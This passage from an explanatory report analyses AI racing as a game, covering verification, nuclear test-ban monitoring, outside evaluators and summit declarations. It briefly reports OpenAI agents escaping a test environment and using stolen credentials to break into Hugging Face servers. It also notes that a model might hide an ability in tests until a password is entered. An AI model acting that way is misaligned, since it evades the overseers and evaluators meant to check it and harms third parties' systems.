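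A firm can now speed up in secret, and its rival keeps pacing until the first of the new models appears. By then the cheater has built a lead that the rival can never close, because both race from then on. The longer the lag, the larger the lead. Pacing survives only if cheating is worth no more than the 4 years of profit that pacing brings. With the numbers above and a constant risk, the longest lag that pacing can survive is:

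| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | None |
| 5.6% | 6 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months matters here only when the risk is close to the lower cutoff. But a firm that could turn a short lead into a permanent victory would gain much more from cheating. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so openness about internal models makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress (see "Third-party verifiers, from nuclear test monitoring to AI evaluation").

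### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how a lead affects the choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, the Frontrunner and the Laggard, each race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C.

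Suppose the two are level and technological uncertainty is low. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 if C is more than about 1.6, so a joint pause is stable above that level. If the other state races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.9. Between these values both outcomes are stable. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Trust". They call the range below it "Preemption", where only racing is stable, and the range above it "Safe Harmony", where both states pause whatever they expect of each other.

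A lead shrinks the range in which both outcomes are stable, as their formulas show:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both act alike | Only joint racing | Racing and pausing both stable | Only a joint pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | Above 3.6 |

In the last row, when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from a loss of control than from its rival. The Laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Once the Frontrunner's chance of winning is above about 79%, no value of C makes both racing and pausing stable, so a summit or declaration could not select between them. Giving the Laggard a share of the prize might still help,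 but it would do so by changing the payoffs.

Greater technological uncertainty, by contrast, makes restraint easier and reduces the need for a selection device. If the states are evenly matched but twice as unsure whether racing will bring victory, a joint pause is stable once C exceeds 0.8, and racing stops being stable at 2.2.

The post and this model give different results when the technology is very dangerous. In the post, racing stays stable until doom is certain, because a side that holds back can't stop the other from building and so doesn't reduce the danger. In this model, a state that pauses may still win and use its AI safely, so if C is high enough, it will pause even against a rival that races.

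### The case that only racing is stable

Many advocates of racing accept that AI is dangerous and still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes this view, sets out the payoffs the view assumes. Each side gets 3 if neither races, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A mediator would be useless here because restraint is a dominated action, and no signal can get a rational player to choose a dominated action.

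Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a fuller argument for this structure. A developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead if its competitors hold back and avoids becoming obsolete if they accelerate. Each developer therefore does better by racing in both cases, although everyone would be better off under joint restraint, because a catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike.

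This argument's weakness is that it counts the catastrophe when comparing joint racing with joint restraint, but not when valuing racing alone. A catastrophe bad enough to make joint racing worse than joint restraint also lowers the value of racing alone. In the post's game, any chance of catastrophe makes joint racing worse than joint restraint, but racing is dominant only while that chance is below the crossover, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only in that range. In a version revised in November 2026, Dasdan presents the dominance of racing as plausible for frontier AI but not established.

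Dasdan also works out how reliable detection must be if the players of a prisoner's dilemma rely on reciprocity. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, v what each round of joint restraint is worth compared with joint racing, δ the weight on the next round compared with this one, and ψ the chance that others detect the cheating. If players restrain until they detect a violation and then race forever, restraint lasts only if

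(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

In the running example with a payoff of 5 for racing alone, G is 1 and v is 2. If δ is one half, cheaters must face at least a 50% chance of detection. If racing alone paid 5.5, the chance would have to be at least 75%, and above 6 even certain detection would not be enough. These figures assume no false alarms.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the stronger claim that even an enormous danger does not slow a race once it has begun. In the model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the winner takes the whole prize V. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. Deployment costs I. The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading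 with following, and leading is better whenever πV > I.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000 and deployment costs 10. The leader expects −130 and the follower expects −200. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a worse catastrophe would raise the upper limit.

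The result assumes that if a player waits, the rival deploys. If nobody deploys, waiting brings 0, so with the numbers above, waiting is better than deploying when the chance that nobody deploys is more than 35%. Tan's calculation shows convincingly that racing is a best response to racing, but not that joint restraint is unstable.

Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default rather than something to deter. Tan uses this point to explain the contrast with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the choice before the race begins. In that model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's assumption is reasonable for developers who have already invested heavily and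 see no sign of restraint, but it is about their expectations, which a selection device is meant to change.

For the same reason, two of Tan's predictions are too pessimistic for a stag hunt. Tan argues that voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race because the winner would still take everything. In a stag hunt, a pause can succeed without changing the payoffs, and a disaster that everyone sees could work as a public signal. It could also make both sides think AI is more dangerous.

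Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, covers both racing and restraint in a series of games between the United States and China. In a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition therefore doesn't always help, since it can also give rivals more chances to hurt each other. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

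### Would secret breakout make any agreement unstable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty is unrealistic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as saying that "breakout" is too easy. He argues that a lead of months could mean permanent superiority, so each side has an incentive to dash for superintelligence and fears that the other will do so.

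Reassurance can remove each side's fear that the other will build, but not its own incentive to build. Secrecy alone does not create that incentive, since in the post's game a side prefers not to build above the crossover, even though it could do so without fear of retaliation. Secrecy does worsen the fear, because neither side can rule out that the other has already started.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest where safety is improving. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the chance of doom at 20% will keep an agreement it trusts. If its researchers secretly reduce that chance to 5%, that side faces a prisoner's dilemma and will break the agreement. Safety research can therefore weaken an agreement to halt development, although the resulting race would be less dangerous. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms may advance as fast as safety allows, faster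 safety progress makes cooperation easier. This suggests that an agreement that ties the pace of development to safety would last longer than one that halts it.

Verification would solve only some versions of the problem. Tan expects that the leader would take the time for safety if monitors could confirm that its rival was years from deployment. But if monitors reported that the rival was almost ready, a lagging player might deploy an unsafe system immediately to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. If the follower received half, neither player would gain by deploying first.

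### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, but the post's formula can be applied to them. Suppose both sides think doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but A puts the chance of doom at 20% and B puts it at 5%. Joint restraint is then the best outcome for A, but B does better by racing whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too.

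Dasdan gives a small game with the same structure.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A would restrain if B did, but B, who is unworried, gains 1 by racing whatever A does, so the only equilibrium is that both race. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if both players are worried.

If both sides put the chance of doom above the crossover, joint restraint is stable, but the less worried side needs more confidence that its rival will show restraint. If B put the chance of doom at 12%, it would have to be 81% confident in A's restraint, while A would need only 44% confidence in B's. An institution that reassures the more worried side about its rival's intentions therefore addresses the easier part of the problem.

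Public statements don't make clear which side of the crossover AI executives are on. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is exactly 10%, and "not zero" could be on either side. The post's conclusion that cooperation is possible by the executives' own standards depends on their seeing doom as much more than 9 times as bad as winning is good.

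Each side may also be unsure what the other believes, and so less confident that the other will hold back. Even if both are worried, B might race because it doubts that A is worried, much as fear spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races. Shared evidence about the danger would help more than another appeal for restraint, provided both sides trust it. But if the evidence reassured the more worried side instead of alarming the other, it could move both below the crossover.

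A different kind of disagreement arises when each side thinks it is the more careful one. In Tan's example, suppose a player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading was worth 70 more than following when both systems were equally safe, but it is now worth 170 more, because following adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 1,000. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to race. If it is possible that nobody deploys, this player will wait only if it thinks the chance of that is at least 57%, up from 35%.

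The two sides may disagree about what counts as racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. If one firm places the threshold higher than its rival does, it can believe it is pacing while the rival sees a violation and starts to race. Enemies in war have the same problem when each regards its own violence as lawful punishment. Uncertainty about the threshold could also bring back free riding, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

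### A matchmaker that charges for deals

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that could not compel anyone but would still change the payoffs. It would arrange deals in which AI labs share computing power, data or ideas, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would use it because it would be cheaper than arranging deals themselves. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to two labs together and would cost them 10 to arrange directly. If the matchmaker charges 6, each lab gains 7 instead of 5. The matchmaker would refuse to arrange later deals for labs that went around it.

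Over time, the research should raise the chance that AGI is safe. Kapelko proves that, under certain conditions, this increase closes Tan's suicide region in finite time. The labs would still race to deploy, but by then deployment would no longer bring an expected loss.

The conditions are demanding. If the research also makes AI more capable, as alignment research sometimes does, the matchmaker can speed up the race, and arranging more deals does not fix this. The proof also assumes that the loser keeps some share of the prize, so it does not cover the pure winner-takes-all race that worries Tan most.

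Sharing resources brings deployment closer, and Kapelko sets the matchmaker's fee equal to the expected harm from that acceleration. The fee therefore grows with the size of the catastrophe, while the labs' gain from a deal does not. If the catastrophe is large enough, the fee exceeds the value of the deal, and no lab will volunteer to pay it. Labs would still take part if the fee were lower, but the matchmaker would then be helping them race without covering the expected harm.

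## Third-party verifiers, from nuclear test monitoring to AI evaluation

A developer that would hold back if it trusted its rival needs evidence of what the rival is doing. A verifier can supply that evidence even if it has no power to punish. How much this helps depends on how accurate and timely its reports are.

### What an accurate report changes

In the stag hunt, a developer does better to restrain if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other is restraining. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is restraining. A verifier inspects B and reports either compliance or a violation, and whichever is true, it has a 90% chance of getting it right. Let p be A's belief before the report and a the verifier's accuracy. By Bayes's rule, A's belief after a report of compliance should be

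pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

Here that is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, so A restrains. If the verifier were right only 60% of the time, the result would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, and A would still race.

A more suspicious developer needs a more accurate verifier. If A's initial belief in compliance is 30%, the verifier must be at least 82% accurate, and if it is 10%, about 95%. Several weak sources can replace a strong one if their errors are independent. Two independent reports of compliance, each 60% accurate, raise a 50% belief to 69%, which is just enough.

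If A's trust in B starts at 50%, a verifier's report is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 10%, so verification leaves trust unchanged on average. It helps because A can restrain itself after a good report, whereas without reports it would always race. B needs the same assurance about A, so the verifier has to report on both.

### What an early report changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 5, no belief about B makes restraint worthwhile for A. But a report that comes early enough for A to respond reduces the gain from cheating. Suppose payoffs accrue evenly over a year, and A restrains until the verifier reports that B is racing, then races too. If the report comes after six months, B receives payoffs at a yearly rate of 5 for the first half and 2 for the second, for a total of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get from restraint.

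In general, if the report comes after a fraction s of the year has passed, a cheater gets 2 + 3s. Restraint is then worthwhile for a developer who thinks the probability that the other will also show restraint is at least 2s/(2 − s).

| Report of cheating arrives after | Cheater's payoff | Confidence needed to restrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 5 | Restraint is never worthwhile |
| 8 months | 4 | 100% |
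| 6 months | 3.5 | 67% |
| 3 months | 2.75 | 29% |
| 1 month | 2.25 | 9% |

A report within eight months therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Faster reports make it easier to cooperate in that stag hunt, because a developer that trusts the wrong partner finds out sooner. So a verifier can do more than select an equilibrium, although the players still carry out all the punishment.

The table assumes that the verifier never errs. If it catches only 60% of violations, the deadline falls from eight months to just over five. The table also assumes that a head start brings no lasting advantage. If a few months' lead could decide the race, even a prompt report might come too late, which is why hidden progress threatened pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

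*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effects in different words, stating that verification detects violations, deters them and lets compliant states build confidence. It adds that states also need enforcement, but in the repeated games it discusses, the other players can provide this simply by retaliating in later rounds.

### A monitored treaty that never took effect

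The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on September 10, 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), but it takes effect only once 44 listed states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, reports that 35 have done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States.

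The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. The CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs it and had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities by February 2026. Seismic stations record ground vibrations, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Analysts can use these signals to locate an event and often to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear, but a deep underground test may release too little to detect.

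The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a February 6 statement by the CTBTO (2026). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. But those were easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted other countries to know about them. These detections show that the sensors work on tests of that size, and that detection doesn't deter a government that has never accepted the ban and gains from being seen to break it.

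The treaty lets inspectors visit the site of a smaller or disputed event, but only after the treaty enters into force. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described a rehearsal in Namibia to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One team played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the visit.

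### An accusation below the detection limit

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, saying that Russia and China were testing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon played down the announcement. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Russia also threatened to resume testing, and Russia and China denied the accusation.

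In February 2026 American officials claimed that China had conducted a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. The CTBTO replied on February 6 that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited this reply to refute the accusation. On February 17 the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-ton level, and the data alone could not show what had caused them.

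The two statements are consistent, but neither shows that China didn't test. A network that can't identify explosions of that size would probably have reported nothing whether or not China had tested. If a small test had only a 5% chance of being detected, the lack of a detection would raise a 50% probability that China hadn't tested to just 51%.

The American estimate of the yield is 10 tons of TNT, but SWP explains that the real figure could be higher. An explosion in a large underground cavern shakes the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling, which can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. If the explosion was decoupled, the true yield would be 200 to 400 tons or more, too much for the small experiments that the treaty allows. The second event could then have been the cavern collapsing.

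SWP takes the accusation seriously but calls the evidence inconclusive. The argument is also partly circular, because the high yield follows from assuming that there was a cavern. Without one, the yield is 10 tons, which ordinary explosives can produce. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, too far for an explosion and the collapse of its own cavern, though locations for such faint events may be badly off. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research center CSIS, reports no sign of a test in the images.

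The dispute is hard to resolve because the nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, while the network can reliably identify only those above about 500 tons. The limits on oil discharges had a similar weakness, since a captain could break them where no one was watching. The United States is trying to narrow the gap. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports on an American experiment with conventional explosives that should make muffled tests easier to detect.

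States could also open their test sites voluntarily. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined. The existing network depends partly on its hosts. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on its territory. The network also depends on its funders, and SWP noted in August 2026 that that year's American contribution was still unpaid.

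### Did monitoring stop the tests?

No state was openly violating the nuclear test ban in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty or its monitoring network existed, so monitoring cannot have started this restraint.

Self-interest explains American restraint fairly well. The United States conducted 1,054 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, and it now spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year to maintain its warheads through simulations and laboratory experiments. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports specialists' warnings that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. The United States therefore does best if nobody tests. But its moratorium allows it to resume if another state does, so it still needs to know whether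 others are testing.

China's restraint is harder to explain this way, because China has the most to learn from new tests. Yet it has not tested openly since 1996, and it responded to the February accusation by urging the United States to recommit to the moratorium. One explanation is that a detectable test would have given the United States a reason to resume testing and brought international condemnation. If the American accusation is true, it supports this explanation, since China would have kept its test small and muffled to hide it. If the accusation is false, fear of detection may still have held China back, but China may also simply want its rivals not to test.

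India and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, have not tested since 1998. Fear of exposure can't explain that, because both had already announced their tests.

In an earlier agreement, from 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but distrust of the monitoring and accusations of cheating helped keep the treaty from taking effect until 1990. Each country carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime, though many would have been legal under the limit.

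Self-interest probably explains most of the decision to stop testing. Monitoring has mattered more for keeping the moratorium going, because it lets each government rule out large secret tests by the others. It offers much less reassurance about small tests, which are what the nuclear powers now argue about.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

North Korea could not keep the vibrations from its nuclear tests within its borders, but training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. Harack and colleagues assess which AI agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

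| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to restrain AI development would mostly fall in the fourth row. Satellites and intelligence agencies can reveal a country's investments in computing and power supply, but they can't reliably show what the chips are doing. A data center training a forbidden model may look from outside like one serving customers. Watching only the largest sites may not be enough either. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to train a model across several smaller ones, and better algorithms could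 also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centers can often take their place. However, inspections might reveal military systems that a state does not want foreigners to study, or methods that a company does not want its competitors to see.

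Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without revealing them:

1. As a data center trains or runs a model, special hardware produces short codes called cryptographic commitments. These reveal nothing about the data but would not match any other data.
2. The verifier receives the codes and keeps them.
3. Later, the developer brings the actual data to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The codes show whether it is the same data.
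4. The verifier's tests run there, and only the results come out. The tests stay secret too, so the developer can't train a model just to pass them.

Both sides see the same results and know that the other has seen them, so the results can also serve as a public signal.

Verifiers could use the "confidential computing" feature that some advanced AI chips already have, which lets people run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Alternatively, states could install new devices on the cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to build and deploy, but they leave open how costly and difficult this would be on a large scale. Adding new verification features to the chips themselves would take years, and nobody can fully check the structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

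Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. Using several methods together would help, for the same reason that two 60% accurate reports did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms and groups them into six layers, each of which could form a verification system, though it lists unsolved research problems.

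Checking the data later protects secrets but gives a cheater more time. In the earlier example, even a perfectly accurate report was useless if it took more than eight months, so a treaty would have to specify how soon developers must submit their data. The scheme also covers only data centers that the verifier knows about. Finding hidden ones would still require satellites, spies and records of where chips have gone.

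States demand more verification when they could lose more if others cheated. As Harack and colleagues recount, governments spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before agreeing to one. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without any verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments expect AI to determine who dominates militarily, they will probably treat it more like chemical weapons than biological ones.

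### Evaluators who need an invitation

Some organizations outside the AI companies already examine their models. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates models and investigates incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Their work comes closer to verification than satellite monitoring can, but they depend on the companies for access.

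According to Harack, developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its training data, algorithms or internal parameters. This limits what a good result can prove, since a model might hide an ability in tests, for example by showing it only after someone enters a password. More importantly for the restrain/race game, testing one model shows little about what else the company is training or using internally.

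A government can depend on a developer's permission as much as a nonprofit does. The British commentator tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the UK institute was the only non-American government organization to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. That suggests the institute has earned some trust, but also that other governments had to do without access. Legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November 2026 would make outside testing compulsory (see "AI summits, declarations and public calls to slow down").

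Evaluators also need employees to speak to them, a further problem that a dispute at OpenAI raised in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

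OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

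The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has good reasons to control confidential information, and one that fears leaks may let evaluators see less. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside monitors inside the company.

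If employees stop talking, an evaluator's report of compliance becomes weaker evidence. Suppose their silence raises the chance of missing a violation from 10% to 50%. The report then raises a 50% belief in compliance to only 64% instead of 90%, which is no longer enough for restraint in the stag hunt.

If every compliant developer gave evaluators access, rivals could treat a refusal as a sign of racing. At present, a compliant developer may refuse just to protect its secrets, so rivals can't tell why it refused. Privacy-preserving tools could weaken that reason for refusing. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without any of them revealing its data to the others.

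## AI summits, declarations and public calls to slow down

Governments and AI companies have mostly tried to encourage restraint through summits, declarations and open letters. Most of these statements bind nobody, so any effect they have must come through expectations about what others will do. In theory, one public statement can do more than many private ones, but a promise should have no effect if everyone would make it regardless of what they intended to do.

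### Why private assurances can fail

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989) shows how much it matters whether players learn something together or separately. In a version with the two developers, AI is equally likely to be mildly or very dangerous. If the danger is mild, a developer that races alone gets 5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great, a developer that races alone gets 3 and the game is a stag hunt. Only A finds out which it is. If the danger is great, A's computer emails B, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The developers then choose whether to race, each knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

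Both might be expected to restrain after a few confirmations. But in the only equilibrium they always race:

1. If A learns that the danger is mild, it races, because racing is better whatever B does.
2. If B receives no email, the danger is mild with 99% probability, since emails rarely get lost. So B races.
3. If A sends an email and gets no reply, either the email or the reply got lost. The email is slightly more likely (50.25%), because B can only reply to an email that arrived. If the email got lost, B races, so A is less than 50% confident that B will restrain. It needs to be two-thirds confident, so it races.
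4. If B replies and hears nothing more, its reply probably got lost. In that case A races, by the previous step, so B races too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After 20 messages, both developers know that the danger is great, and each knows that the other knows, but each is still unsure whether its last message arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the general argument.

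The chain continues only because a developer needs more than 50% confidence to hold back. If racing alone gave a payoff of 1 when the danger was great, each developer would need only 40% confidence to hold back, and both could do so once the first email had arrived.

Few people would reason through 20 steps, and most would probably trust the other side after two or three confirmations. But the first steps are realistic, because governments that exchange private assurances may not know whether the other side believed them. If both governments are in the room when someone announces that the danger is great, neither has to wonder whether its last message got through. Restraint is then an equilibrium, although racing remains one too.

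Who attends a summit also matters. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the email game, shows that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. An absent government can watch the summit on television, but the governments attending can't see how it reacts.

### How a date can help

Governments also need to act at the same time. Preparing for serious negotiations takes staff, money and political favors, and a government wastes them if the others aren't ready. If ten governments each pick one of the next five years at random to make this effort, the chance that they all pick the same year is about one in two million. They can solve this problem by choosing a date that everyone already has in mind.

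Manulak (2022), in *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, calls such dates temporal focal points. One example is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which drew 178 countries and led to three environmental conventions. Manulak finds no crisis or discovery that explains the timing. Most of the problems had been growing for at least a decade, and the solutions had been prominent for at least five years. Countries met in 1992 mainly because it was 20 years after an earlier UN conference in Stockholm. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two short bursts, one in the early 1970s and one in the early 1990s.

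Two bursts are not much evidence, and the second also followed the end of the Cold War, which made many kinds of agreement easier. Organizers may also make more of an anniversary when governments already want a deal. A date can only help governments that have something to gain from agreeing. Otherwise, they will probably mark the occasion with a vague statement.

### Aumann's objection to promises

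A summit brings the players together on a fixed date, but what they say there is usually still cheap talk. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even in a stag hunt. A player who wants the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans will make the promise either way, so the promise is no evidence of those plans.

The objection depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 2 instead of 3, the same as for joint racing, a developer that planned to race would not care what its rival did and would have no reason to lie. If it were 1, the developer would want its rival to race too, so a false promise to hold back would hurt it. The game is still a stag hunt in both cases, but promises can be informative. A developer that races to win will usually prefer its rivals to hold back, so the objection probably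 applies to AI.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that it matters whether players choose their action before or after they speak. A player who has already decided to race will promise restraint only to deceive, but one who speaks before deciding can reason that the other side will believe the promise and that keeping it is then the best choice.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's objection with 160 people in Manchester. They played two stag hunts in which the risky action paid 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. In the first game, the safe action always paid 800, so the objection did not apply. In the second, the safe action paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so the objection applied. Before choosing, both players announced what they intended to do. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*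 (Charness, 1998) reported a similar experiment with 162 people in Barcelona, but only one player in each pair sent a message.

| Experiment | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Both took the risk, without messages | Both took the risk, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manchester, first game | No | 2% | 70% |
| Manchester, second game | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Barcelona, message before action | Yes | 19% | 86% |

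The Manchester results support Aumann. When both players had promised to take the risk, they kept their promises 96% of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second. In the second game, talking also raised the share of pairs in which only one player took the risk, from 27% to 47%. The comparison isn't perfect, because taking the risk required 80% confidence in the other player in the first game and 87.5% in the second.

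In Barcelona, however, messages worked about equally well in all three of Charness's games, even though the confidence players needed ranged from 67% to 87.5%. Higher risk therefore doesn't explain why messages had so little effect in Manchester. The reason may be that one clear proposal works better than two simultaneous promises, or that the two groups of students differed.

Charness also tested Farrell's point by making senders choose their action before writing their message. Promises then worked far less well, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but players defected 90% of the time.

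These results suggest that a promise of restraint means most when the developer has not yet decided what to do. A company that calls for restraint when its next model is half trained is more like the senders who had already acted, so its past actions may be a better guide than its words. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich found that in games where talk should not be credible, letting players see each other's past actions worked better than letting them talk.

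### Five declarations, 2023 to 2026

A declaration can coordinate restraint only if the parties can tell what it requires them to do. The table shows the main documents from the AI summits, along with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026.

| Document | Who signed | Who stayed out | Action that outsiders could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No leading AI power | None |
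| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Publish a safety framework by the next summit |
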